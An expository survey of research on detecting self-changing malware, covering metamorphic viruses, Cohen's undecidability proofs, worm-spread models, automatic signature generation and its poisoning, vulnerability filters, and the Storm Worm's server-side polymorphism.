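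### Must a virus that rewrites itself stay readable?

A metamorphic virus must analyse its own code before it can rewrite it. Lakhotia, Kapoor and Kumar (2004), in *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, called this the virus's Achilles' heel. Each generation's output is the next generation's input, so a virus that disguised its code too well for its own engine to analyse could not change again. They argued that if the engine can analyse the code, a scanner should be able to do so by the same method and apply the rewriting rules in reverse. They conceded that defenders would first need a sample to learn the rules from.

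In the second part of the article, Lakhotia and colleagues worked out how the idea would apply to Evol, a relatively simple virus from July 2000. Evol's rules always make the code longer, so reversing them always makes it shorter, and the process must eventually stop. If it stopped at the same minimal program for every copy, one signature of that program would detect them all.

They left open whether it would. If one rule turns A into C and another turns B into C, a program that finds C cannot determine whether to restore A or B. Simile gives some reason for doubt, since Perriot and colleagues observed that its simplifying step could shrink the code to different forms.

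The argument also applies only to code that the engine has to read again. In Simile, only the body beneath the decryptor has to remain readable. The engine builds each new decryptor from a template and never needs to analyse an old one, so the virus's author could make the decryptor as obscure as he liked, provided that it still ran.

Even a readable virus body is hard to detect if the scanner doesn't know where it is. A running virus doesn't need to search for itself, but a scanner must find it among the host's instructions. Lakhotia and colleagues listed separating virus from host as an unsolved problem, and the practical methods struggled with it. All 11 of Martinsen's misses were failures to reach the decryptor, and Perriot's prototype needed Zmist's starting point as an input. The scanner also has less time. Zmist rewrites itself once per machine, while a scanner has to examine every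 program quickly enough for customers to tolerate. The self-analysis argument is therefore a good reason to think an analyst with a sample can work out how a metamorphic virus changes, but a weak reason to expect fast or automatic detection.

### Why metamorphic viruses stayed rare

Antivirus companies received samples of Simile from several large corporations in Spain, which Perriot and colleagues took as a sign of a minor outbreak. The virus also appeared on a preliminary supplement to the WildList, a register of viruses in circulation. *Detecting self-mutating malware using control flow graph matching*, by Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga, therefore slightly understates Simile's spread when it describes Zmist, Simile and Evol as prototypes of a kind of malware that had not yet appeared in the wild.

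Better detection does not convincingly explain their rarity. Martinsen cites a February 2008 comparison in which only 7 of 14 antivirus products detected every sample of Zmist's second version, and 8 of 14 detected every sample of its fourth. Zmist was seven years old by then and still had not become widespread, even though about half the products missed some samples.

The effort required is a more likely reason. The engine took up nine tenths of Simile's code, and the virus was so complex that it sometimes destroyed the files it tried to infect. Zmist could infect only programs that met a long list of conditions. Both viruses also spread by infecting program files on local and network drives, which was slower than spreading by email. Ször and Ferrie observed in 2001 that writing a new email worm took little more than the ability to cut and paste.

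Researchers expected worms and metamorphic viruses to merge, because a worm could deliver a metamorphic engine to thousands of machines overnight. The Hybris worm could update itself with new modules, and its writers had created one for metamorphic infection. That module was apparently a test, and researchers had not found it in circulation.

The people writing malware also changed. Martinsen quotes Mikko Hypponen of the antivirus company F-Secure, who said in 2006 that criminal gangs seeking money had replaced hobbyists. Zombie published his engines in magazines for other virus writers to admire. A gang could alter its malware on its own computers before sending it out, so it had less reason to spend months on an engine that rewrote itself on the victim's machine.

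## What has been proved about detecting changing code

Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no tools can produce a scanner that never makes a mistake, although better tools and more time might have helped the scanners that missed Zmist and Simile to catch them. The proof predates Cascade and applies to every kind of virus. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. The definition doesn't require a virus to do damage.

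### Cohen's proof

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given any program, D eventually answers "virus" or "not a virus", and the answer is always right.
2. Build a program that runs D on the program's own code. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects a file. If D answers "virus", it does nothing.
3. Suppose D answers "virus". The program then infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
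4. Suppose D answers "not a virus". The program then infects a file, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.

D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist and the problem is undecidable. The argument also works for behavior other than infection. For example, if the program prints HELLO instead of infecting a file, the same steps prove that no detector can always predict whether a program will print HELLO.

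The proof has a small gap, which Selçuk, Orhan and Batur describe in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*. Franz Steinparz pointed out in 1991 that D might itself be a virus. The program in step 2 would then infect files just by running D, so the answer "virus" would be correct. Cohen had by then published a more formal proof based on the halting problem, and Evans gives a similar, short argument in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Take any program P and build a new program that runs P, then infects a file. While P runs, the new program redirects all of P's changes to a temporary copy of the files, so P can't infect anything. The new program is therefore a virus exactly when P finishes. A perfect virus detector could then determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

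Cohen also proved that no program can always determine whether two evolved forms of a virus are equivalent. Suppose a detector could. Let P1 and P2 be two forms of one virus that differ in a single line, and let each run the detector on the pair. If the detector reports that they are equivalent, P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they are not equivalent. If it reports that they are not equivalent, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. The detector is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

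This result rules out perfect code normalisation, which would reduce two programs to the same form exactly when they were equivalent. It matters less for a scanner that only has to block both P1 and P2, since both infect other programs whatever the detector's output, and the difference in question is one printed digit.

### A virus that every detector gets wrong

Cohen proved that every detector fails on some program, but that program could be different for each detector. Cohen thought that a suitable scheme could detect any particular virus, and gave the example of a virus that always begins with the line 1234567. David Chess and Steve White showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) that some viruses have no error-free detector.

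3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains that Chess and White treated a changing virus as a set of programs. Each program in the set eventually produces every other, directly or through its descendants, and the set includes every program for which this is true. They also used a looser definition of detection. By Selçuk and colleagues' account, a program detects a virus V if it:

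- returns "true" on every program infected with V;
- returns "false" on every program not infected with any virus;
- returns either "true" or "false" on a program infected with some virus other than V.

The last condition makes the definition looser, since a detector may confuse one virus with another.

Chess and White's virus, W, runs a subroutine on its own code. If the subroutine returns "true", the program stops. Otherwise it spreads, and the new copy may have any other program as its subroutine. For any proposed detector C, one possible form of W has C as its subroutine. If C returns "true" on that form, the program stops without spreading, so C has flagged a program that is not a virus. If C returns "false", the program spreads, so C has missed a copy of W. C also fails under the looser definition, because the program is either W or not a virus at all.

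The form that defeats a given detector would almost never arise by chance. If W filled a one-kilobyte subroutine with random bits, the probability of producing one particular detector would be 1 in 2^8192, or about 1 in 10^2466. But an attacker with a copy of the detector could insert it deliberately.

W is also easy to catch if some false positives are acceptable. In 3OHA's presentation, W rewrites only the subroutine, so the few lines around it stay the same in every copy. A scanner that searched for those lines would find every copy, but it would also flag programs that contain the same lines and stop without spreading. Few users would need those programs. Chess and White made only modest claims about the practical impact of their result. It mainly dispels the notion that anyone with a copy of a virus can always write a detector for it that has no false positives.

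### The cost of checking a virus of limited length

A virus of limited length has a limited number of forms, so a program could in principle check them all, given enough time. In *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (2003), Spinellis showed that perfect detection of such a virus is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a formula's variables makes the formula true. With N variables there are 2^N choices. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would provide a fast method for all of them.

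Spinellis connected the two problems by designing a virus that carries a formula, a counter and a flag. The counter starts at 0 and the flag at false. Each generation evaluates the formula, using the counter's binary digits as the values of its variables. If the formula is true, the flag becomes true and stays true. Each generation then adds one to the counter.

Take the formula "(x0 or x1) and not x0". It has two variables, so there are four choices to try:

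| Generation | Counter at start | x0 | x1 | Formula | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations the counter is 4 and the flag is true. If no choice satisfied the formula, the flag would still be false. So a detector that can determine whether the form with counter 4 and flag true descends from the original virus can also determine whether the formula can be satisfied. With two variables, a detector could run all four generations, but with 50 variables it might have to run about 10^15 generations.

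The difficulty disappears if the detector doesn't have to be perfect. Spinellis describes a "good-enough" detector that reports every program containing the virus's copying function, whatever the flag and counter, and runs in time proportional to the program's length. Its false positives are programs that the original virus could never have produced, but they also copy themselves, so a user would want them blocked anyway.

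Spinellis saw a strong resemblance between this virus and real metamorphic ones such as Simile. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a real virus need not be one of them. He was more worried that metamorphic viruses would leave scanners with patterns too short to be reliable. He noted that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given 4-byte pattern. The formula N / 256^k gives about four expected accidental matches on such a disk.

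### Undecidable does not mean hopeless

About half the antivirus products tested in 2008 caught every sample of the second version of Zmist, a metamorphic virus. This result does not support Augusto's (2026) argument in *Metamorphism*, based on undecidability, that metamorphic viruses are "virtually undetectable" by the antivirus products on the market.

The inference fails because the theorems imply only that a detector must make some mistakes, not how many. Evans points out that they are compatible with a detector that is right nearly all the time. Programmers still test their software, even though almost every interesting question about what programs do is undecidable, including whether they will print HELLO.

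Evans also notes that the proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so if a program runs for more steps than there are states, it must have repeated one and will never stop. In principle this makes the halting problem solvable for real machines. But a computer with just 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so this method is no help in practice, and tolerating errors is far more useful.

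One such imperfect tool, built by Christodorescu, Jha and others, searches programs for general patterns of malicious behaviour, such as a decryption loop or mass mailing, although matching such patterns perfectly is undecidable. Selçuk and colleagues report that it detected all seven variants tested of the email worm Netsky and all seven of Bagle. It missed all seven of Sober because the prototype could not handle calls to a Microsoft programming library. It correctly passed 97.78% of the harmless programs tested and could not disassemble the remaining 2.22%. The sample of worms was small, but the failures had ordinary technical causes.

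However, an average error rate can mislead when an attacker is looking for the errors. Cohen observed that a virus writer who knows a particular detection scheme can always get around it, in the simplest case by changing the line 1234567 to 123456. The theorems therefore give defenders good reason to expect that no detector will work forever. Cohen thought it sensible for users to run different defences, so that one virus could not defeat them all.

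A detector for a single known engine, such as the one Stolz proposed in 1992, has an easier task. *Metamorphism, Formal Grammars and Undecidable Code Mutation* (2007) treats each engine as a grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols, to examine when exact detection is possible. If every rule replaces a single symbol regardless of its surroundings, a program can quickly check whether the grammar could have produced a given piece of code. If the rules are unrestricted, no program can check every case. The toy decryptor with 94 million forms is an easy case because a scanner can compare each instruction with the few permitted alternatives, without listing all the forms. But the article presents an engine, PB MOT, whose output no program can always identify correctly, so even full knowledge of an engine does not guarantee a perfect detector.

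Imperfect detection can also slow a virus that evades it. Cohen suggested raising an alarm when a rare event, such as one program modifying another, happens more often than normal. A virus writer who knew the threshold could stay below it, but only by making the virus spread more slowly.

### Stopping the spread without detection

Evans notes that the theorems do not rule out limiting what a suspicious program can do without deciding whether it is a virus. A computer could run the program, redirect all its file changes to a temporary copy, and later discard the copy. The program then could not infect a real file, but it also could not save any useful work, so a practical system would have to allow some changes and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such a system could not be perfect, but somebody would have to define malicious behaviour precisely enough to block it without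 blocking useful programs.

Cohen looked for ways to protect against viruses by restricting how people share information. A virus can spread widely when three conditions hold: users share information, recipients can pass it on, and recipients can run it as a program. Isolating every user removes the first condition and stops the virus from spreading, but it also prevents people from using each other's work. The third condition can be removed from a mail system that can only display messages, but not from a computer on which people write software.

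The remaining option is to limit how far information can spread. Under what Cohen called a flow distance policy, the system attaches a number to each piece of information and adds one whenever a user shares it. Information produced from several sources takes the highest of their numbers, and information above a set limit becomes unusable. If the limit is two and each user shares programs with five others, a virus that starts with one user can reach at most 5 + 25 = 30 others. Rewriting itself doesn't help the virus spread further, because the system counts how many times information is shared and never examines the code.

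A flow list is more flexible. The system records every user who has affected a file, and a rule specifies which combinations of users are acceptable. For example, a user might accept programs from two colleagues only if a third, trusted colleague has also approved them. Administrators can also divide systems into closed groups, as in network segmentation, so that an infection stays within one group.

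Rules designed to protect secrets don't by themselves keep viruses out. The Bell-LaPadula model, a standard for military systems, stops information from flowing down to users with lower clearance but lets it flow up. In 1984 Cohen demonstrated a virus that moved from a lower security level to a higher one on such a system without exploiting any flaw. Keeping a virus out also requires controlling incoming information.

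Of these policies, only complete isolation can be enforced exactly. Tracking exactly which information has influenced which file is NP-complete, so a practical system has to estimate. If its estimates are cautious, it blocks some harmless information, and Cohen argued that such a system would become less and less usable for sharing and move towards isolation.

Cohen's measurements suggested that partial limits could still help if they covered the right people. On one Unix system, a virus starting from any of five system accounts would reach 160 users on average, typically within a minute of their logging in. From one of seven ordinary accounts, it would reach 24 users in about ten hours. Cohen recommended that administrators use separate accounts for everyday work, and expected simple changes in procedure to slow a virus by several orders of magnitude without making the system less useful.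 The data were limited, and Cohen did not report testing the changes.

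## Polymorphic network worms and automatically written filters

Cohen's test viruses spread only when users ran infected programs, but a worm that exploits a flaw in network software can spread without any user action. On July 19, 2001, the worm Code-Red v2 began probing random internet addresses for a known flaw in Microsoft's web server. It infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) reports that experts at the time wrote worm signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a new worm appeared. Repairs took even longer, and most of the machines that Code-Red could infect stayed vulnerable for sixteen days.

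### How quickly a defence must react

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, used a standard model of epidemics to work out how quickly any defence would have to act. Suppose that N machines are vulnerable and that each infected machine probes r random addresses a second. The internet of the time had 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so an infected machine finds vulnerable ones at an average rate of

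β = rN / 2^32.

Some of those machines will already have the worm. If i is the share of vulnerable machines infected so far, that share grows at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i).

For Code-Red, N was 360,000 and r about 10, so an infected machine needed about 12,000 probes, or 20 minutes, to find a victim. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected machines would double about every 14 minutes. If an analyst took three hours to produce a signature, the number would double about 13 times in the meantime, an 8,000-fold increase.

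Moore and colleagues simulated address blocking, which drops all traffic from machines known to be infected, and content filtering, which drops any traffic that contains the worm's signature. They first assumed that every machine on the internet took part and received each update at once. Luck in the first few probes strongly affects an outbreak, so they ran at least 100 simulations of each case. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections below 1% after 24 hours in 95% of outbreaks.

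Against Code-Red, address blocking had to react within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours. The 20-minute limit is the time an infected machine needs to find a victim, so the outbreak dies out if the defence blocks most infected machines sooner. Content filtering can take longer because one signature stops every copy, whereas address blocking requires identifying each infected machine separately. Against a faster worm sending 100 probes a second, holding infections to 10% required address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes.

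The advantage of content filtering over address blocking depends on the worm's code staying the same. Moore and colleagues note that in the extreme case, defenders would need a separate signature for every machine a polymorphic worm infected, and content filtering would work no better than address blocking. For a worm as fast as Code-Red, this would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes.

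They then modeled partial participation, using a map of the internet's routes and the locations of Code-Red's actual victims. With content filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks and a two-hour reaction time, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because so much traffic between other networks passes through those providers. But even filters at the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18% for a worm sending 100 probes a second, however quickly the providers reacted. Although these providers covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines, an average of about one probe a second from each infected machine would still get through, a tenth of Code-Red's full speed.

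### Finding what an exploit must contain

Several earlier research systems could write worm signatures automatically, but each looked for a single long string common to all copies of a worm. A polymorphic worm may not contain such a string, so Newsome, Karp and Song built Polygraph to look for several short ones instead.

They expected such strings to exist because a worm can vary less than a virus. A virus can change any of its bytes as long as the program still runs, but a worm must also send a message that triggers a particular flaw in a server's software. The message must contain the words or codes that lead the server to the faulty part of its program. Many exploits also take control by overwriting an address in the server's memory, and only a few values will work there. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen flaws and found that exploits of nearly all of them required some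 fixed content.

The fixed pieces are usually too short or too common to serve as signatures on their own. In one attack on the Apache web server, they were about two bytes of a memory address and ordinary parts of a web request, such as "GET" and "Host:". Polygraph calls such pieces tokens and combines them into signatures.

Take three harmless messages that stand in for copies of a worm:

1. `k4TEAwq9zJAMb`
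2. `TEA7q9xx2hJAM0c`
3. `pp8dTEA5JAMmy`

Polygraph first extracts every string of at least two bytes that the messages share, and drops pieces such as `EA` that occur only inside a longer token. From the first two messages alone it would extract `TEA`, `q9` and `JAM`. The `q9` is a coincidence, and a filter that required it would miss the third message. With all three messages, only `TEA` and `JAM` remain. Polygraph can then build three kinds of filter:

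- A conjunction blocks any message that contains both tokens, in any order.
- An ordered signature blocks a message only if `TEA` comes before `JAM`. It would let "JAM AND TEA" through, but would wrongly block "STEAM ENGINE JAMMED".
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score, based on how much more often it occurs in suspicious traffic than in innocent traffic, and blocks a message whose total exceeds a threshold.

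A given three-byte token appears in 1,000 random bytes with a probability of about 1 in 17,000. Two different tokens both appear with a probability of about 1 in 280 million, and requiring a particular order halves that probability. Real traffic is less random, so Newsome and colleagues measured false positives on 125,301 recorded web requests and a million recorded requests to a DNS server, which translates internet names into addresses. Their test worms used real exploits, with random bytes wherever the exploit allowed them, so the learner could not rely on the worm's own code.

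| Filter | Innocent web requests blocked | Innocent DNS requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | 0.33% |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Ordered signature | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Bayes signature | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

None of these filters missed a worm once Polygraph had at least three samples. With two samples, they missed every new copy, for the same reason that `q9` would have spoiled the toy filter. The ordered signature's 0.0008% is one web request and the conjunction's 0.0024% is three, so the difference is weak evidence that order matters.

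Polygraph took less than ten seconds to produce a signature from 100 samples of one worm. But it relies on another system to pick out suspicious traffic, and that system will make mistakes, so Polygraph groups similar samples before it writes conjunctions or ordered signatures. This took up to ten minutes for 25 samples. With grouping, Polygraph still found the right signature when 50 of 55 samples were innocent requests, but it also wrote extra signatures that blocked about 1% of innocent web traffic. Ten minutes would fit within the 20-minute limit for Code-Red but be too slow for a worm sending 1,000 probes a second.

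This work prepared for polymorphic worms before worm authors had adopted the technique. Newsome and colleagues called that delay "pure serendipity", since ready-made polymorphism tools were easy to find.

### Samples that mislead the learner

Polygraph learns from messages that the worm's author wrote. The same three researchers showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that the author could exploit this even if every message was labelled correctly. In the toy example, suppose that every early message also contains `PIE`, which serves no purpose. Polygraph would include `PIE` in its conjunction, and a later message without it would pass the filter. Polygraph would correct the filter after seeing such a message, but the author could include hundreds of other useless tokens and drop them one at a time.

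Newsome and colleagues estimated how many machines a worm that probes random addresses would infect before a learner produced a correct signature. They assumed a million vulnerable machines and a learner that watches 1,000 addresses and distributes each new signature instantly. The worm reaches vulnerable machines about 1,000 times as often as watched addresses, so it infects roughly 1,000 machines for each sample the learner collects. If five samples are enough for a correct signature, the worm infects about 5,000 machines, or 0.5%. If the worm has 400 useless tokens, the learner needs 400 samples, and by then the worm has infected 330,000 machines, or 33%. The total is less than 400,000 because later probes often reach machines that already have the worm. Any delay in writing or distributing the signatures would increase the number of infections.

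The Bayes signature resisted this attack because it does not require every token to be present. Newsome and colleagues found another way to defeat it, using tokens that also occur together in a small share of legitimate traffic. The resulting signature either blocks that traffic or misses the worm, and more samples do not help.

A better learner can reduce the problem. Hamsa, a later system that stops adding tokens once a signature is specific enough, missed 5% of copies in a test with randomly varied useless tokens, while Polygraph missed 70%. But *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves lower bounds on how quickly any learner of this kind can reach a correct signature when an adversary supplies the samples. Each extra sample a learner needs means more infections, so its speed matters as much as the accuracy of its final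 signature.

### Attack code that is too varied to model

Polygraph ignores the worm's code and looks at the parts of the message that the exploit requires. Another approach would be to describe the code itself, or at least the decryptor, which has to be executable. *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) tested whether that was possible for shellcode, the code that an attacker injects into a program through a flaw.

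They first compared decryptors from six existing mutation engines. Some engines left obvious traces that a signature could detect; one put the same nine-byte string in every decryptor. But the traces differed between engines, so a signature for one would not catch the others.

Song and colleagues then searched for ten-byte sequences that behaved like a decryptor, meaning they read and changed nearby memory. A program repeatedly altered and recombined the sequences it had found and tested the results in an emulator. After several weeks it had collected about two million different sequences and was still finding new ones as fast as before. Their byte values were spread almost evenly across the whole range, leaving little for a statistical model to learn. The researchers concluded that defenders could not hope to model polymorphic code as a class.

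Two million is a tiny fraction of the 2^80 (about 10^24) possible ten-byte sequences, so the search could not show how many of them work as decryptors. The random alterations would also have produced some of the variety. The test was also less demanding than a real attack, in which decryptors typically have 30 to 50 bytes and must restore a specific program. Still, a signature list that has passed two million entries and keeps growing is already impractical.

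The result does little to undermine Polygraph, whose tests had assumed completely random code bytes. It is a stronger objection to signatures taken from decryptors, which had also failed against the polymorphic viruses of the 1990s. Emulation was the response to those viruses, and *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* applies it to network traffic. Its prototype, Nemu, runs incoming data as if it were a program and looks for behaviour typical of shellcode, such as decrypting itself. Song and colleagues preferred to model a site's normal traffic and send anything unusual to a closely monitored copy of the server.

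### Filters written for the flaw

A filter can also describe the flaw a worm exploits instead of the worm itself. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) defines a vulnerability signature as one that matches every exploit of a given flaw, including polymorphic and metamorphic variants.

Suppose a program sets aside space for a 16-character name but never checks the length of the name it receives. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, where it may overwrite something that controls what the program does next. This common flaw is called a buffer overrun. A filter that drops every message with a name longer than 16 characters stops every exploit of this flaw, whatever the extra characters are. It also causes no false positives if legitimate names never exceed that limit.

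*Shield* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2004), a system built at Microsoft, applies such filters on the vulnerable machine before messages reach the program. Its filter for Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database server, checks whether a message to a certain port exceeds the legal length. Some flaws are dangerous only at a particular point in an exchange of messages, so Shield can also follow the exchange and check the message that arrives at that point.

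The software's maker can write the filter as soon as it learns of the flaw, which may be long before anyone writes a worm. Code-Red and Slammer exploited flaws for which patches had long been available, but many administrators had not installed the patches. A patch may require a restart, break something else and be hard to remove. Microsoft had to revise the patches for eight of its 49 security bulletins from 2003 because of side effects. A Shield filter needs no restart, and an administrator can test it on recorded traffic and remove it easily.

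Wang and colleagues judged that a worm could have exploited the flaws in 12 of those 49 bulletins. All 12 were buffer overruns that Shield could cover. The filter for Slammer produced no false positives in the 36 cases of the manufacturer's test suite. On a fast network, the prototype reduced a server's throughput by about a quarter. The Windows mechanism that intercepted the messages caused roughly half of that reduction.

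Shield works only if the flaw is known, the filter can read the traffic, and a dangerous message can be recognised without running the target program. A worm could therefore evade it by using an undisclosed flaw or by attacking through an application's own encrypted connection. Flaws in web browsers often fail the third condition, because a filter might have to run a page's scripts to find out whether they are harmful. Of the 49 bulletins, 24 concerned flaws that can be exploited only if a user takes some action, and these were usually hard to cover. Wang and colleagues discounted them because a worm could not spread through them unaided, but a virus or Trojan horse could still use them.

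Vigilante, which Costa, Crowcroft and others presented in 2005, addresses unknown flaws. As *Paragraph* describes the approach, some machines run the vulnerable software under close monitoring, which detects when a message takes control of the software. The system then identifies the features of the message that made the attack succeed, such as the length of a field, and builds a filter from them. Useless tokens don't mislead it, because removing them would not affect the attack. The monitoring slows a server considerably, so only some machines can run it all the time.

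This approach assumes that the worm attacks a monitored machine early and that the filter reaches other machines before the worm does. In the *Paragraph* model, with 1,000 monitored addresses and a million vulnerable machines, a worm that probed at random would infect about 1,000 machines before it reached the first monitored one. A worm whose target list left out the monitored machines might never reach one. A worm that logged in with stolen passwords would get past both Shield and Vigilante, because a valid login exploits no software flaw. A worm without a fixed set of exploits would require a new filter for each flaw it used.

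### Limits on contacting new machines

Code-Red needed about 12,000 probes to find each victim, and few ordinary programs contact so many unfamiliar addresses. In 2002, Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol proposed that every machine limit how quickly it connects to addresses it has not contacted before. The limit doesn't require a signature, a sample or any knowledge of the flaw the worm exploits. Moore and colleagues report that it could slow a worm up to tenfold if every machine used it, with little effect on most legitimate traffic.

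A rate-limited worm would still grow exponentially. If the limit allowed one new address a second, compared with Code-Red's ten, then under the epidemic model infections would double about every 2.3 hours instead of every 14 minutes. The time available for content filtering would rise from two hours to about 20, long enough for an analyst to write a signature by hand. Rate limiting is therefore most useful in combination with another defence that can use the extra time.

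The benefit of a rate limit shrinks quickly if some machines don't have one. If half of them have no limit, infected machines send an average of 5.5 probes a second, and infections double about every 25 minutes. The machines without a limit do most of the spreading, and the owners of the other machines cannot prevent this. Wang and colleagues point out that malware can also disable a filter on the machine it infects unless the filter runs with higher privileges than the malware. The same applies to a rate limit.

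Even a limit that works on every machine depends on the worm having to try many addresses to find a victim. A worm that already had a list of vulnerable machines would waste almost no probes. If its copies divided the list among themselves and each contacted only one new address a second, the number of copies could at first double about every second. A worm could also stay within the limit by spreading slowly or by following connections that its host already makes. Wang and colleagues therefore considered rate limiting useful mainly against fast worms. A slow worm gives defenders more time to respond, but they first have to notice it.

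## The Storm Worm and the turn to behavioural detection

The Storm Worm depended almost entirely on users' actions, and filters written for a software flaw worked poorly against such attacks. Holz, Steiner and colleagues report in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (2008) that they received their first Storm email on 29 December 2006. It wished the recipient well for 2007 and carried the malware as an attachment. The name comes from emails sent in January 2007 about a windstorm in Europe. Other messages linked to web pages that attacked the visitor's browser or tried to persuade them to install the program. Storm was hardly a worm by the strict definition, since it usually needed someone to open a file or click a link.

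Infected machines joined a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls. They sent spam and flooded chosen targets with traffic. At times Storm produced more than 10% of the spam that reached the researchers' decoy addresses.

### A new file every minute

Holz and colleagues repeatedly downloaded the Storm program from the same web server and found that its size and hash changed every minute. The operators were running it through a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine to restore it when it starts. Storm was therefore polymorphic in much the same way as the viruses of the 1990s, but the operators' server produced the new forms.

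Other observers reported longer intervals between repackings. Schneier's *The Storm Worm* (2007) gives about 30 minutes, as does a reader quoted in a diary on the security site DShield. Virus Bulletin's *Peerbot* (2007) gives hourly repacking as an example. Storm's operators changed their methods often, so each figure may have been right at the time.

A new version every minute makes 1,440 a day, and one every 30 minutes makes 48. Even at the slower rate, vendors would have had at most half an hour to turn a captured sample into a signature and deliver it to customers before the next version appeared.

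The security company Commtouch blocked more than 5,000 variants in Storm's emails during the first four days of the January outbreak, according to eWeek's *Storm Worm Continues Surge Around Globe*. eWeek's *Commtouch* reports a peak of more than 7,000 in one day, or nearly five a minute, so the operators must sometimes have produced variants in batches or on several machines. Commtouch's total count passed 40,000. In Computerwoche's *RSA*, the company's president said that a variant had often stopped circulating by the time its signature came out. Commtouch had a commercial interest in saying so, but the one-minute interval that Holz and colleagues measured supports the claim.

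A signature for the program inside the packing could in principle have matched every version, as such signatures did for the older polymorphic viruses. But the scanner first had to unpack the program, and Holz and colleagues describe Storm's packer as one of the most advanced in circulation.

### What defenders lost when the engine moved

Every virus that used Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine carried the engine inside it, so Bontchev could generate thousands of samples at will, and Yetiser could measure how often the engine produced its rarer decryptors. With server-side polymorphism, the engine stays on the operators' server, and analysts can download only finished files, no faster than the operators make them. At one a minute, a collection the size of Bontchev's, about 9,469 samples, would take six and a half days, and the operators could change the packer in the meantime. DShield also warned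 that excessive downloading from Storm's machines had provoked flooding attacks.

Moving the mutation engine to a server also removed the metamorphic virus's need to analyse its own code, which Lakhotia and colleagues had called its Achilles' heel. The server can generate every variant from the same clean original, so the variants have to run, but the engine never has to analyse them. The engine can be any size, and improvements to it take effect at once without being sent to infected machines.

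An engine like Simile's took great effort to write, whereas Virus Bulletin judged the cost of running a repacking system to be minimal. According to eWeek, Commtouch said that server-side polymorphism had been the main way of distributing email malware since the end of 2006.

Storm's operators now depended on the network to deliver each file to victims and to let infected machines return for orders, so defenders could look for fixed points in it. Schneier describes how the operators made this difficult by spreading control over many servers and hiding them with fast flux, which constantly changes the addresses an internet name leads to.

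### The part of Storm that stayed fixed

Infected machines found their instructions the same way however often Storm was repacked. They used a peer-to-peer network, in which machines pass messages to one another without a central server. Each machine searched this network for a key, which worked like the number of a mailbox where the operators had left instructions. The program calculated the key from the date and a random number between 0 and 31, so each version of Storm had 32 possible keys a day.

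Holz and colleagues could collect the keys without taking the program apart. They ran it on an isolated machine, recorded the key it searched for, restored the machine to a clean state and started again. If all 32 keys are equally likely, finding every one takes on average

32 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/32) ≈ 130 runs.

By setting the machine's clock forward, they could also obtain the keys for future days.

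The researchers then published large numbers of false entries under one of Storm's keys. Within minutes the operators' entries had almost disappeared from ordinary search results, and they returned when the researchers stopped. A search that queried every machine in the network could still find them, so a redesigned Storm might have withstood the attack. The network carried about 1,000 Storm keys a day, which points to about 30 versions with separate sets of keys. Disrupting the whole botnet would have meant continuously collecting and flooding all of these keys. Still, the method would have worked equally well on every repacked copy of a given version.

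Estimates of the botnet's size varied. Holz and colleagues estimated that between about 5,000 and 80,000 infected machines were active at once in Storm's first network. According to slides from the security conference REcon, Microsoft's removal tool cleaned about 275,000 machines in the first week of September 2007. The two figures are compatible because many infected machines are switched off or disconnected at any given time.

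### The flood of new samples

Symantec (2009) published its yearly counts of new malicious code threats:

| Year | New threats, to the nearest thousand | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 21,000 | |
| 2003 | 19,000 | 8% fewer |
| 2004 | 69,000 | 3.7 times as many |
| 2005 | 113,000 | 1.6 times as many |
| 2006 | 141,000 | 1.2 times as many |
| 2007 | 624,000 | 4.4 times as many |
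| 2008 | 1,656,000 | 2.7 times as many |

The number of new threats detected rose most sharply in 2007, Storm's first full year. The 2008 total, about 4,500 a day, made up over 60% of all the threats Symantec had ever detected. Help Net Security's *Threat report finds malicious activity continues to grow at a record pace* gives the same total as a count of new signatures.

These figures measure an antivirus company's work better than the amount of distinct malware, because one signature can cover many files and one program can require many signatures if its packing changes. They also do not isolate the effect of server-side polymorphism. Symantec attributed the growth to an underground market in which specialised groups produced and distributed customised malware. Even if Symantec had counted each of Storm's 40,000 variants separately, they would have made up only about 6% of the total for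 2007.

Signatures still worked. According to Help Net Security, they helped Symantec block an average of more than 245 million attempted attacks a month in 2008. But server-side polymorphism let attackers repeatedly exploit the delay before each new signature arrived.
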